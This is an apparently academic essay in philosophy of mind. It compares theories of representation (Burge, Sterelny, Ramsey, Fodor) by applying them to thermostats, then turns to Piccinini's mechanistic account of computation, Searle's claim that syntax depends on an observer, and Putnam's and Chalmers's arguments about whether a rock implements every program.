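Burge's criterion, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), comes from the science of perception. A person 1.8 metres tall takes up about 10.3° of your field of view at 10 metres and about 5.15° at 20 metres. Her image on your retina shrinks by about half as she walks away, but you don't see her shrink.

The angle can't tell you her height, because a child of 0.9 metres standing 10 metres away also takes up 5.15°. A system that can estimate the distance as well can work out the height:

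height = 2 × distance × tan(angle ÷ 2)

This gives 1.8 metres for the woman at both distances. Psychologists call this ability size constancy, and there are similar constancies for shape, colour and loudness. Burge thinks a system with this ability separates the object from the stimulation it causes. The strip in a thermostat lacks this ability, because it bends when it gets warm, whatever has warmed it.

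Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* how Burge thinks constancy works. Any image on the retina could have many causes, and the visual system settles on one by favouring those that are likely in the perceiver's normal surroundings. It does so automatically and unconsciously, and it can make mistakes. If a trick room makes your visual system treat a woman 20 metres away as though she were only 10 metres away, it will register her as 0.9 metres tall, half her actual height, even though the image on your retina is just what it should be.

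Burge holds that constancies are both necessary and sufficient for perception. He thinks that any perceptual state must also have the biological function of indicating something, but he denies that this function is enough, because a state can be useful without being accurate. For example, a bird that takes off at every rustle is usually wrong about predators but may live longer as a result.

Adams and Maher give shivering as an example of a response that has a function but involves no constancy. Its function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped, but it can also occur when the temperature hasn't dropped. Burge would still call it a mere sensory response, because it concerns the state of the body rather than anything outside. His theory therefore implies that neither the thermostat in the brain nor the one on the wall represents temperature.

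Frogs have a better claim to perceptual constancy than thermostats do. Adams and Maher quote a summary of experiments which found that frogs usually ignore small spots cast on the retina by large, distant objects and snap at large spots cast by small objects nearby. This suggests that frogs respond to an object's real size, whereas earlier researchers thought that certain cells in the eye made them snap at any small, dark spot moving across the retina. The finding rules out a spot on the retina as what the frog's state represents, but it doesn't help us choose between a fly and a lead pellet of the same size.

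### Cameras and plants

Adams and Maher doubt that it matters whether a system responds to something near or far away. Burge says constancy distinguishes appearance from reality, but they reply that an image on the retina is as real as the object that causes it. They add that a sphere casts the same image from every side, and that nobody thinks we perceive cubes but not spheres. The image of a sphere still shrinks with distance, which weakens the example. But their main point stands, and Burge has to explain why compensating for variation in the stimulus should turn a response into a representation.

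Morgan (2018), in *Mindless accuracy*, offers the digital camera as a counterexample. A white shirt looks white both in daylight and under a yellowish lamp, although it reflects different light in each case. Digital cameras also correct for the difference, using methods that engineers took from theories of human vision. One method assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey and treats any overall tint as the colour of the lighting. The camera therefore has colour constancy as Burge describes it, but presumably has no mind.

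Burge could say that the camera's pictures represent colours only for us. But then constancy isn't sufficient for the kind of representation he wants to explain. He could also say that a state represents something only if its accuracy helps to explain what the system does, and that this happens only in psychology. Morgan replies that it happens in botany too. *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant, has an internal clock that lets it produce an insecticide at the time of day when insects are most likely to attack. Botanists explain the plant's survival partly by the accuracy of the clock.

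Morgan also argues that the accuracy of a plant's clock is different from its usefulness. If some insects evolved to attack a little later, when the insecticide had run out, an accurate clock would be the worst one for the plant to have. He concludes that the clock represents the time of day but that plants have no minds. If he is right, whether a thermostat represents anything is a separate question from whether it has the beginnings of a mind, though Searle and most of his opponents treat them as one question.

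### Several cues, and a stand-in

Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is about how animals keep track of things when other animals have reason to deceive them. Many simple creatures rely on a single cue that triggers a fixed response. Some ants, for example, recognise a dead nestmate by the oleic acid it gives off. If an experimenter dabs oleic acid on a live ant, the others carry it to the refuse pile even if it struggles. An animal that tracks something robustly uses several cues, so it can still be right when one cue fails or a rival fakes it.

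Sterelny also asks whether the information is tied to one response. The ant's chemical cue leads only to removal. A monkey that has worked out where a leopard is might hide, give a warning or go home by another route, depending on what else is happening. He calls a state "decoupled" when it tracks something without determining the response.

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey asks what we add to an explanation when we call a state a representation. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when somebody pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. The designer put it there because it responds this way. Yet nobody thinks it represents the trigger, and we can understand how the gun works by treating the pin as just a link in a chain of causes. Ramsey thinks the same is true of mere detectors, including many that scientists have found in the brain.

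Dretske would answer that the state in his trained rat controls bar pressing because of what the state indicated during training. Ramsey thinks this explains how the state got its role, but that the role is still that of a relay.

Ramsey contrasts relays with things that a system uses as stand-ins, as we use maps. Suppose a driverless car has to get through an S-shaped passage. One design has rods at the front that turn the wheels away from a wall when they hit it. Another has an S-shaped groove inside, with a pin that moves along it as the car advances and turns the wheels at the right moments. Both designs are entirely mechanical, but to explain why the second car gets through, we have to mention that the groove has the same shape as the passage. Ramsey counts the groove as a representation and the rods as relays.

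### Three thermostats compared

The learning thermostat has something like the groove. Its model of the house could be as simple as this:

degrees gained per hour = h − k × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

Here h is the heat from the furnace and k is the rate at which the house loses heat. Suppose that the thermostat has estimated h = 2 and k = 0.02 from its records, that the house is at 17 °C, and that the family wants it at 20 °C by 7:00 a.m. If it is 0 °C outside, the house will warm by about 1.6 degrees an hour, so the furnace has to start at about 5:10. If it is −20 °C outside, the house will warm by only about 1.2 degrees an hour, so the furnace has to start at about 4:35. The thermostat calculates the start time before the house begins to warm, and the result is right only if k matches the house's actual rate of heat loss.

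The same model lets the thermostat correct for McCarthy's candle. If one sensor jumps from 18 °C to 30 °C in a minute while the others don't change, the thermostat can discount the reading, because no furnace heats a house that fast. Its estimate of the room's temperature stays the same although the stimulation has changed, as Burge's criterion requires.

| | Bimetal strip | Programmable thermostat | Learning thermostat |
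|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor: responds to a property that figures in no law | No | No | Only if it works out something like "the family is away" |
| Burge: has a perceptual constancy | No | No | Arguably, when it discounts the candle |
| Sterelny: tracks one thing by several cues | No | No | Yes |
| Ramsey: uses a stand-in | No | Perhaps, if its clock is one | Yes |

For Fodor, the model of heat loss makes no difference, since temperature and heat loss are properties that physicists study. The motion detectors matter much more, because if they have registered nothing for two days, the thermostat may classify the family as away, and being away is not a property that appears in any law of physics. For Ramsey, the model matters most, and a motion detector that simply turned down the heating would be another relay.

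An ordinary computer can meet all four criteria, though not just by adding 2 and 2. A spam filter responds to a property that appears in no physical law, and it relies on many cues because spammers use disguise, much as Sterelny's hostile animals do. Any phone that corrects the colours in its photographs has a constancy, and route-planning software uses a stored map in place of the roads. Dennett thought that there was no particular point at which his thermostat, as it was enriched, began to represent. Each of these theories identifies such a point, but none of them separates all animals from all machines.

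### Did they choose the criteria to fit the verdict?

On all four theories, the bimetal strip represents nothing, but this agreement isn't much evidence for any of them. A strip differs from a person in many ways, and someone who had already decided that thermostats don't represent could call any of these differences the essential one. This objection applies most strongly to Fodor, because he was looking for a way to avoid attributing representations to ever simpler things, down to paper clips.

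A fairer test is how an author responds when a criterion gives a result they didn't want. Burge could exclude the camera by ruling that only living things can perceive, but the only support for that rule would be that it excludes the camera. According to Morgan, Burge doesn't seem inclined to do this, and is optimistic about extending his notion of representation to artificial systems. Ramsey does best on this test. He excludes relays because calling them representations explains nothing, and he applies the same standard to brains, even though it disqualifies many states that neuroscientists usually call representations.

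Adams and Maher propose instead that a system has original intentionality only if it can change its own behaviour when it gets something wrong. A man who ought to shut his mouth can do so, but a window that ought to be shut can't shut itself. They deny that constancy mechanisms meet this condition by themselves. The learning thermostat appears to meet it, at least as they word it. If someone insulates the roof, the house will reach 20 °C too early, and the thermostat will lower its value for k until its predictions are accurate again.

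Searle would probably respond as he did to the robot reply. If he sat inside the learning thermostat and followed its rules by hand, he would never find out that one of the symbols records how fast a house loses heat, or even that there is a house. Adding sensors and improving the model would only give him more symbols and rules to work with.

This reply assumes, as it did in the robot case, that somebody inside has to know what the symbols mean. But Searle can fairly ask why meeting any of these criteria should produce a belief, and Morgan's plants suggest that a system can meet at least one of them without having a mind.

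Searle's list of thermostats, stomachs and hurricanes is harder to defend against these theories. Anyone can test whether a camera has colour constancy by changing the lamp, and whether a thermostat has a working model of the house by opening a window. The results don't depend on how an observer interprets the device, and a hurricane would fail both kinds of test. Searle may still be right that these differences have nothing to do with minds, but he would need another argument to show it.

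## Rejecting the choice: computation that is neither meaningful nor everywhere

Fodor, Burge, Sterelny and Ramsey all tried to say what it takes for a system to represent something. Gualtiero Piccinini starts instead from computation, which he thinks requires no meaning and happens in computers but not in stomachs or hurricanes. If he is right, the third premise of Searle's dilemma is false, because a computer without meaningful states would still do more than take something in, transform it and put something out.

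### Digits without meaning

Piccinini developed part of this view with Andrea Scarantino in *Information processing, computation, and cognition* (2010). They complain that cognitive scientists rely heavily on the notions of computation and information processing but discuss them very imprecisely. They begin with digital computation, which processes strings of digits by a general rule. A digit, in their sense, is any state that the machine can reliably distinguish from its other states, so a letter or a voltage can be a digit, and a digit need not stand for a number. The rule only has to specify which output strings result from which input strings. Since the machine doesn't have to store the rule or follow a fixed list of steps, many neural networks perform digital computation too.

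Piccinini and Scarantino point out that a computer can put meaningless words in alphabetical order, just as it can meaningful ones. The rule depends only on the letters and their order in the alphabet. "Blorp" comes before "zind", although neither word means anything to the computer or to anybody else.

Müller (2009) argues in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that a computer can run a program without understanding it. The argument uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with a rule, which doesn't. A vending machine that takes coins and drops a can acts in accordance with a rule, and Müller thinks a computer running a program does no more than this, because loading the program only sets switches that determine what happens next. This is a reply to the suspicion that the program itself must be meaningful.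 The man in the Chinese room understands his instructions, which are in English, and the philosopher John Haugeland argued that we can make sense of a computer as running a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. Searle has no reason to object to Müller's reply, since he also thinks that computers run their programs without understanding anything.

Whether brains perform digital computation is an open question. Neurons send trains of brief electrical spikes, and the rate of these spikes seems to matter most. Analogue computers process quantities that vary continuously. Piccinini and Scarantino cover all these cases with their wider notion, "generic computation", which operates on medium-independent vehicles. A vehicle is whatever the process operates on, such as a string of letters or a varying voltage. It is medium-independent if the process depends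 only on differences between its parts along some dimension, whatever the parts are made of.

Piccinini and Scarantino conclude that digital computation can occur without Shannon information, natural information or meaningful content, and that each of these can occur without digital computation. The computer in a car uses digits that correlate with the state of the engine, but when a computer multiplies two numbers that somebody typed in, the digits may correlate with nothing in its surroundings. But Piccinini and Scarantino hold that any system that processes information in any of these three senses performs generic computation, since carrying information doesn't depend on a particular physical make-up.

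### Sorting with voltages and beads

Suppose a device has to put three items in ascending order. Its rule is to compare neighbours from left to right, swap them whenever the left one is greater, and start again until there is nothing left to swap. If the list is 3, 1, 2, it changes as follows:

3, 1, 2 → 1, 3, 2 → 1, 2, 3

One device stores the items as 3, 1 and 2 volts, and a circuit compares neighbouring voltages. Another has three cups holding three, one and two beads. A balance tips towards the heavier of two neighbouring cups, and levers swap the cups if the heavier one is on the left. The same rule describes both devices because it depends only on which item is greater. The rule applies whether the beads stand for the ages of three children or for nothing.

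In digestion, stomach acid unfolds proteins, and the enzyme pepsin cuts them into shorter pieces. A rule that describes this process has to name the substances, because pepsin cuts proteins but does nothing to voltages or beads. A machine that carried out matching steps with beads would not have digested anything.

Piccinini and Scarantino warn against confusing medium independence with being achievable in several ways. Candles, light bulbs and fireflies all produce light by different means, but producing light is not medium-independent, because the result has to be light. Sorting a list is medium-independent because the items only have to end up in order, whatever physical form they take.

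In *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, on The Brains Blog, Piccinini says he adapted the idea from the philosopher Justin Garson. Garson used it in 2003 to describe how Edgar Adrian, an early researcher on nerve signals, thought about information. A pattern of nerve impulses has a structure that many other physical mechanisms could have.

### The mechanistic account

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, rejects the received view that a computational state's meaning helps determine which computational state it is. He thinks its function determines this instead. People may interpret a computation, but on his view the interpretation isn't part of what makes it that computation (The Brains Blog, *Computation without Representation*).

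Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) gives a full definition of computation. As Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) sets it out, a system computes if it is a mechanism with functions, one of which is to manipulate vehicles by a rule that is sensitive only to differences between parts of the vehicles. Philosophers call this the mechanistic account because it explains what a computer does by its parts, their functions and their organisation, much as a biologist explains what a heart does. Piccinini's earlier version covered only digits, so he later widened it to include analogue computers.

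Piccinini's account requires a computing system to have a function, whereas a simpler account requires only that we can match the system's physical states with the states of a computation. *Does Computation Require Representation?* (The Brains Blog, 2015) gives his objection that the simpler account implies that everything computes, because almost any physical system fits some computational description. Searle relied on such a matching when he later claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

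Piccinini and Scarantino claim that all processing of natural information is generic computation. If their definition of computation didn't require a function, this claim would also imply that hurricanes compute, provided that hurricanes process natural information. They say that natural information is almost everywhere, and they don't restrict what counts as processing it. Warm seas strengthen hurricanes, so a hurricane's strength carries some natural information about the temperature of the sea. Piccinini and Scarantino can avoid the conclusion that hurricanes compute because their 2010 definition counts a process as generic computation only if its function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles, and hurricanes have no function.

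For Millikan, functions depend on history. Piccinini instead defines a function as a stable contribution to a goal of an organism, such as survival, which both organs and artefacts can make. Swampman's visual system would therefore presumably compute from the moment he appeared, though on Millikan's theory it would represent nothing. Searle could object again that functions depend on our values. Piccinini could answer much as Millikan's defenders do, but he would still have to explain why contributions to survival, rather than to something else, should determine what computes.

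### Searle's list

On this account, the items on Searle's list no longer belong together:

| | Function | Could another medium do the job? | Does it compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding machine | To produce sums | Yes | Yes |
| Typewriter | To print characters on paper | No | Probably not |
| Stomach | To digest food | No | No |
| Thermostat | To keep a room at a set temperature | In part | Unclear |
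| Rainstorm | None | – | No |
| Hurricane | None | – | No |

The adding machine is the easiest case. It can be built from toothed wheels or electronic circuits, and the same rule for manipulating digits describes both. It would compute even if nobody interpreted its digits as numbers.

A typewriter also works by a rule. The A key prints a capital when the shift key is down and a small letter otherwise. This rule can be stated without mentioning ink. But a typewriter's function is to put marks on paper, and a machine that produced the right letters as a series of voltages would be a keyboard, which doesn't print. A typewriter is therefore more like a lamp than a sorting device. One could argue that the linkage between its keys and its type computes a trivial function, and Piccinini's definition doesn't clearly rule this out.

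The thermostat is a harder case. Keeping a room warm is medium-dependent, since the device has to respond to temperature and the result has to be warmth. But the thermostat controls the furnace by comparing the room's temperature with the one set on the dial, and we can state the rule for this comparison without mentioning metal or heat: the output is 1 if *a* is less than *b*, and 0 otherwise. The two sorting devices make the same kind of comparison. Dennett's point that the same mechanism could regulate a water tank also suggests that the comparison is medium-independent.

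Whether the thermostat computes therefore depends on whether comparing is one of its functions. The householder bought it to keep the room warm, but an engineer might divide it into a sensor, a comparator and a switch, and say the comparator's function is to compare. Piccinini requires only that computing be one of a system's functions, which favours the engineer. But a bimetal thermostat has no separate comparator, because the strip that responds to the temperature also closes the circuit. A programmable thermostat is a clearer case. At least its processor computes, because it compares digits from the sensor with a stored schedule.

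Piccinini and Scarantino's claim about natural information seems to favour counting the bimetal thermostat as computing too, because its contact carries natural information about the room and controls the furnace. But Piccinini says in the blog post on medium independence that a state can carry natural information in the usual sense without being medium-independent. If so, the thermostat might use such information without computing anything.

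Searle could argue that even if only thermostats and adding machines compute, whatever they share with a computer can't be what makes something a mind. Defenders of strong AI can agree, because they claimed only that running the right program is enough for a mind, not that any computation is. The longer list was a stronger objection because it suggested that whatever computers share with brains, they also share with the weather.

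### How much depends on functions?

Shagrir agrees that computing has to be medium-independent, but he thinks this condition excludes very little by itself. Every physical process has some medium-independent description. For example, we could describe a stomach as passing through states 1, 2 and 3 and give a rule for their order without mentioning food. Piccinini can reply only that following this rule isn't the stomach's function.

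Shagrir imagines that certain points of equilibrium in the stomach matter for an organism's health. A medium-independent process in the stomach would then contribute to survival, but he doubts that we would call the stomach a computer. He also asks why a galaxy, which maintains its stability and produces new stars, doesn't have survival as a goal. The galaxy poses little problem for Piccinini, because his definition refers to the goals of organisms. The stomach is a better objection, because it plainly has functions and Piccinini needs a principled way to say what they are.

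Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), accepts that some things compute and others don't. He distinguishes two ways to understand medium independence, and argues that Piccinini's account fails. Medium independence is hard to make strict enough as a condition without making it too strict. Stomachs meet the condition if we require only that some description of a process leave out its material. If we require that the material make no difference to how the process works, brains may not meet it, because the signals between neurons depend on particular chemicals. Piccinini and Scarantino think that the aspects of spikes that matter, such as their rate, don't depend on the material, but this claim about brains could turn out to be false.

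### Identifying a computation by its content

According to Shagrir, Piccinini's account leaves out meaning. Shagrir holds that laptops and brains compute partly because their states represent things, while stomachs and hurricanes, whose states represent nothing, don't compute. Fodor had put a similar view in the slogan "no computation without representation", and Rescorla, in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, describes such views as one of Piccinini's main targets.

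Shagrir also argues that content helps determine which computation a system performs. Suppose a device connected to a water tank has low, medium and high outputs. If low and medium both mean that the tank is safe, and high means that it is about to overflow, low and medium count as the same computational state. If medium also means that the tank is about to overflow, it is grouped with high instead. Regrouping the outputs can change which function the device computes without changing anything inside it, just as some logic gates compute "and" or "or" depending on how we group their voltages. But if low and medium meant "cheap" and high meant "expensive", the grouping would be the same as in the first case, and so would the computation.

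Piccinini can answer that the device's external connections may settle the grouping without any appeal to meaning. If the medium and high outputs both ring a bell and the low one doesn't, medium belongs with high. This is convincing for a device with one bell, but in a brain the same signal may go to several places that respond to it differently, and it is less obvious which of them should determine the grouping.

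If having content were enough for computation, a typewriter would compute, because what it prints also has derived meaning. Shagrir therefore adds that the relation between a computing system's inputs and outputs must mirror a relation among the things they represent. An adding machine meets this condition. When someone enters "2" and "3" and it shows "5", the relation between these numerals mirrors the relation between two numbers and their sum. The relation between the keys a typist presses and the characters printed does not seem to mirror any relation among the things her letter is about.

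Shagrir allows that the meaning of a laptop's states comes at least partly from its users. Searle could accept this and still say that a computer has no meaning of its own. He could add that if computation depends on content, it also depends on users. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, concludes that anyone who wants an objective account of computation should keep representation out of it. Shagrir is less worried, because he thinks scientists can discover what a system computes even if computation isn't objective in the strongest sense.

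Other philosophers look for a compromise. Shagrir reports that Rescorla thinks content helps to identify computations in cognitive science, while computer scientists mostly do without it. Miłkowski, in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, says that defenders of the mechanistic account allow for computers whose symbols mean nothing, but don't want to abolish talk of meaning. Philosophers have mostly used representation to explain computation, but Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, suggests that an account of computation based on functions could help to explain representation.

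### Is understanding more like sorting or digestion?

Piccinini and Scarantino claim very little about the mind. They say that cognition involves generic computation, but they call this trivial because they defined generic computation broadly enough to cover whatever brains do with neural spikes. Brains and computers therefore share something that hurricanes lack. But the computer that controls a car's fuel injection has it too, and nobody concludes from this that the car understands fuel.

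The mechanistic account is thus a good answer to the charge that everything processes information, but it is little help to strong AI. A system can meet all of Piccinini's conditions even if none of its states mean anything to it. Müller argues that a mind that computes over meaningless symbols therefore could not give them meaning, because it would need processes such as attention and intention, which already involve meaning. Dretske would deny this, since he thinks conditioning gives his trained rat's brain state a meaning without the rat intending anything.

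Medium independence also exposes a weakness in Searle's comparison with simulated storms. A simulated rainstorm leaves us dry because getting wet requires water. But a computer that simulates the device with the beads actually sorts the list. Defenders of strong AI think understanding is like sorting in this way. Searle thinks it is more like digestion, and compares the way brains produce intentionality to the production of milk and bile. Piccinini's definition could settle the matter only if we knew whether a complete account of how people understand a story has to name any of the substances in their brains, and nobody has such an account.

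## Is syntax a physical fact or an interpretation?

Piccinini can separate computers from hurricanes only if it is a fact about a computer that it manipulates digits. In 1980, Searle took it for granted that a computer does have symbols and manipulates them by their shape. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) called this assumption a mistake. He now held that even a machine's syntax exists only relative to an observer who treats some of its physical states as symbols.

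Searle argues that physics doesn't supply syntax. He presents this as a separate argument from the Chinese room, which he had used to argue that syntax doesn't supply semantics. He says he should have seen the newer argument ten years earlier.

Searle had also changed his target, from strong AI to what he calls "cognitivism", the weaker view that the brain is a digital computer, regardless of how its symbols get their meaning. Someone could accept the Chinese room argument and still be a cognitivist.

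### Carburettors, pigeons and chairs

Turing's machine writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer has no such tape or numerals inside it, only things that somebody could treat as 0s and 1s. These needn't be electrical. Searle cites Ned Block, who described logic gates that work using cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn, who suggested that trained pigeons could peck out the steps of a Turing machine.

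Cognitivists see nothing odd in building computers from many materials, since engineers can do the same with thermostats. Searle thinks the cases differ because we define a thermostat or a carburettor by the physical effect it produces, so only materials that can produce that effect will work. But we define a computer by its 0s and 1s, and its physics matters only because it must allow somebody to assign them.

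If assigning symbols to something is enough to make it a computer, then everything is a computer. Searle says that so many molecules are moving in the wall behind him that some pattern of their movements has the same formal structure as WordStar. On the textbook definition, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any program that the brain runs.

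Searle doesn't rely on the wall example. He says that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, perhaps by requiring certain causal relations between the program's states, or by requiring that people can program the machine. Zenil (2012), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, later proposed a definition of the second kind, in which a system computes to the extent that its behaviour changes when someone changes its starting conditions. Searle thinks such restrictions don't help, because syntax would still depend on an observer: "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics."

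Searle compares computers with chairs. Explorers might find a boulder shaped like a chair, but it wouldn't function as a chair until somebody used it or thought of it as one. Similarly, scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of vi, a text editor. He says the pattern would be a computation only if some agent interpreted it as one.

Searle concedes a good deal here. On his account, whether events in a brain have the structure of vi is a fact, just as it is a fact whether a boulder will support a sitter. Cognitivists can reply that this structure is all they meant by computation. If Searle reserves that word for patterns that somebody interprets, they can use a different word for the structure.

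Searle is right that we don't define "symbol" and "same symbol" in physical terms, but it doesn't follow that symbols depend on an observer. We don't define a knot by its material either, and people can tie the same knot in rope, wire or hair. Yet whether a shoelace has a knot in it doesn't depend on who is looking. A knot can also explain why a thread doesn't slip through cloth, whether the thread is cotton or silk.

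Searle denies that programs explain anything in this way, because a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He considers an awkward example, in which we say that pressing a key had a certain result because the machine was running vi and not emacs, another text editor. He answers that this explanation works by referring to the intentions of whoever programmed the machine, much as we might explain why a book begins with happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But if we know that the machine is running vi, we also know what the other keys would have done, and we would know this even if the program had come about by accident.

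### The approaching car

Suppose Searle sees a car coming towards him. A standard computer model of vision takes in data about the light on his retina and prints the sentence "There is a car coming toward me." According to Searle, the light instead sets off a specific series of electrochemical reactions in his brain that ends in a visual experience, an event as concrete as a hurricane or digesting a meal. People confuse the experience with the model's output because the same sentence can record both.

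Somebody encodes the information that goes into a computer and interprets the symbols that come out, but nobody does this for the brain. Searle therefore concluded in 1990 that the brain's own workings involve no information processing. In 1980 he had said that people process information when they do arithmetic or answer questions about a story. The two statements are compatible because in 1990 he was using the phrase in the cognitive scientists' sense, in which a system takes in one set of symbols and puts out another.

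The example is weaker than it looks, because the programmers chose to have the model print a sentence and could have connected it to a steering wheel instead. The psychologist David Marr, whose theory of vision Searle criticises, thought the visual system produces a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asks who reads it. A computer's user reads its output, but the brain has no such user unless we imagine a little person inside it. However, one part of a system can use another part's output without reading it, as a furnace circuit uses the position of a thermostat's contact.

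Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, discuss a locust neuron whose firing peaks when an object on a collision course fills a certain angle of the locust's view. This peak usually makes the locust try to escape. Neuroscientists describe the neuron as computing, and one description is that it multiplies by adding logarithms, although nobody encodes its inputs or reads its output.

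Searle would say that the scientists have attached this description from outside. We could equally say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, and he thinks this would teach us nothing about hammering. To show that the neuron is different, cognitivists need a test for computation that doesn't rely on anybody's interpretation.

### Putnam's rock

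Hilary Putnam had already argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that no such test would exclude a rock. He offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that specifies which state follows which. If he was right, a rock runs whatever program is supposed to be enough for a mind.

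Take a program with two states, A and B, which always goes from A to B and from B to A. Then watch a rock for four minutes. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it. Let s1 be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the range in the next minute, and so on up to s4. If s1 and s3 both count as A, and s2 and s4 both count as B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. Someone else could match the same four minutes with a program that goes from A to B to C and then stays there:

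| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| Alternating program | A | B | A | B |
| Program that stops at C | A | B | C | C |

The rock never returns to an earlier state, so no state of the rock ever has to stand for two different states in the table. The method therefore works for any table and for a run of any length.

Rocks have no means of receiving inputs or producing outputs as a computer or person does, so Putnam drew a more limited conclusion about programs with inputs and outputs. He argued that anything that produces the right outputs for its inputs implements every program that would produce the same outputs from those inputs. Two people with the same dispositions to behave would then be running the same programs, whatever was going on inside them. Functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system's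 internal states are organised, would become equivalent to behaviourism, which considers only how the system is disposed to behave.

### Transitions that never happen

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that the rock's states never repeat. He also allows odd states such as "s1 or s3", because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. But he objects that a program's table covers more than what a machine happened to do, since it specifies what must follow each state, however the machine got into it.

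The rock went from s1 to s2, but if a cloud had covered the sun, it might have gone into a state that counts as neither A nor B. The table may also have lines that this run never used, such as "after C, go to A", and nothing in the rock corresponds to C. Putnam has matched the rock with the record of one run, which is much easier than matching it with the program. For Chalmers, therefore, a system implements the program only if it has a physical state for every state in the table and would make every transition in the table, including those that never come up.

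Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program's run. Chalmers can grant this and deny that a trace is enough. But suppose two machines go through exactly the same states all afternoon, and one lacks a circuit that neither would have used. By Chalmers's definition, only the machine with the circuit runs the whole program. It is hard to believe that an unused circuit could determine which machine was thinking. Chalmers notes that Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem about conscious experience in 1989, and leaves it for separate treatment.

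This is a serious problem for the claim that running a program is enough for a mind, but not for the claim that running a program is a physical fact. Parts of a mechanism are physically there even when they aren't being used, like a car's brakes when nobody is braking.

### What a rock still computes

Chalmers himself tries to repair Putnam's argument, and partly succeeds. Suppose a rock contains a "clock" and a "dial". A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a mark on the surface. The clock's successive states can count as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, A, B, A when it is at 2. The dial is in fact at 1, but if it had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to A, as the table requires. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every program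 that takes no input.

Chalmers is untroubled by this because such programs are trivial. Each follows a fixed path from its starting state, like a wind-up toy, whereas a thinking person could have responded differently if something else had happened. When a program takes input, its table branches. In state A, for example, the program might stay there if the input is 0 and go to state B if the input is 1. A rock that goes through the same series of states whatever the input doesn't implement such a program.

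But a machine that keeps a record of all its inputs can easily satisfy the new requirement. For example, a simple machine might output 0 whatever number it receives, while a complicated program works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If somebody gives the simple machine a dial and a camera to record its inputs, it implements the complicated program too. Each possible series of inputs leaves a different record, so each record can count as whatever state the complicated program would have reached. Chalmers admits that this result is counterintuitive.

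His remedy is to consider the parts of each state. Real programs have many variables that affect one another, so he requires each part of a program's state to correspond to a separate region of the machine, and the regions to affect one another as the program specifies, whatever combination of states they are in. A camera that records inputs lacks this structure, but the bead-sorting device has it. Each cup is a separate region, and if someone had dropped two extra beads into the middle cup at the start, the levers would have made different swaps, as the sorting rule requires.

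Chalmers's definition still allows some false implementations. If every part of a system recorded the previous state of all the parts, an observer could again match it with almost any program. But a system with three such parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks such systems shouldn't count as implementations, though he hasn't worked out how to exclude them. His definition may also be too strict, because many computers move data around in memory, so a variable doesn't always occupy the same region.

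Searle's claim also holds for very small programs. Chalmers says that every system implements a program with one state, and that most systems implement some program with two. A bimetal thermostat implements a program of about this size. Cold leaves its contact closed and warmth leaves it open, whichever state it started in, and anybody can check all four transitions with an ice cube and a candle. But a rock passes the same test if we count it as "closed" when it is cool and "open" when it is warm. So Searle is right that the thermostat's program is nearly everywhere, but he is almost certainly wrong that a wall implements WordStar, because the wall would need regions that respond to one another, and to each keystroke, as WordStar's variables do.

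### A gate that computes two functions

These conditions still leave observers with a choice. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electronic gate with two inputs that responds differently to low voltages (L, under 2.5 volts), medium ones (M, from 2.5 to 5) and high ones (H, above 5). It outputs H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise.

An engineer who counts L and M as 0 and H as 1 will find that the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. Another engineer, who counts L as 0 and both M and H as 1, will find that the same gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR.

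| Inputs | Output | L and M count as 0 | M and H count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| L, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| M, M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both engineers' descriptions meet Chalmers's conditions, because the groups are ordinary ranges of one physical quantity and the gate would respond as the table specifies even to inputs it never receives. Neither engineer is using Putnam's trick. When two medium voltages go in and a medium voltage comes out, it is equally true that two 0s have produced a 0 and that two 1s have produced a 1.

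The engineers' freedom has limits, though. If someone counts both L and H as 0 and M as 1, two 0s sometimes produce a 0 (from L and L) and sometimes a 1 (from L and H), so the gate computes no function under this grouping. No grouping makes it compute "exactly one input is 1" either. As Fresco and colleagues put it, matching a system's physical quantities with symbols begins with a scientific hypothesis about the system, which has to meet the usual standards of evidence.

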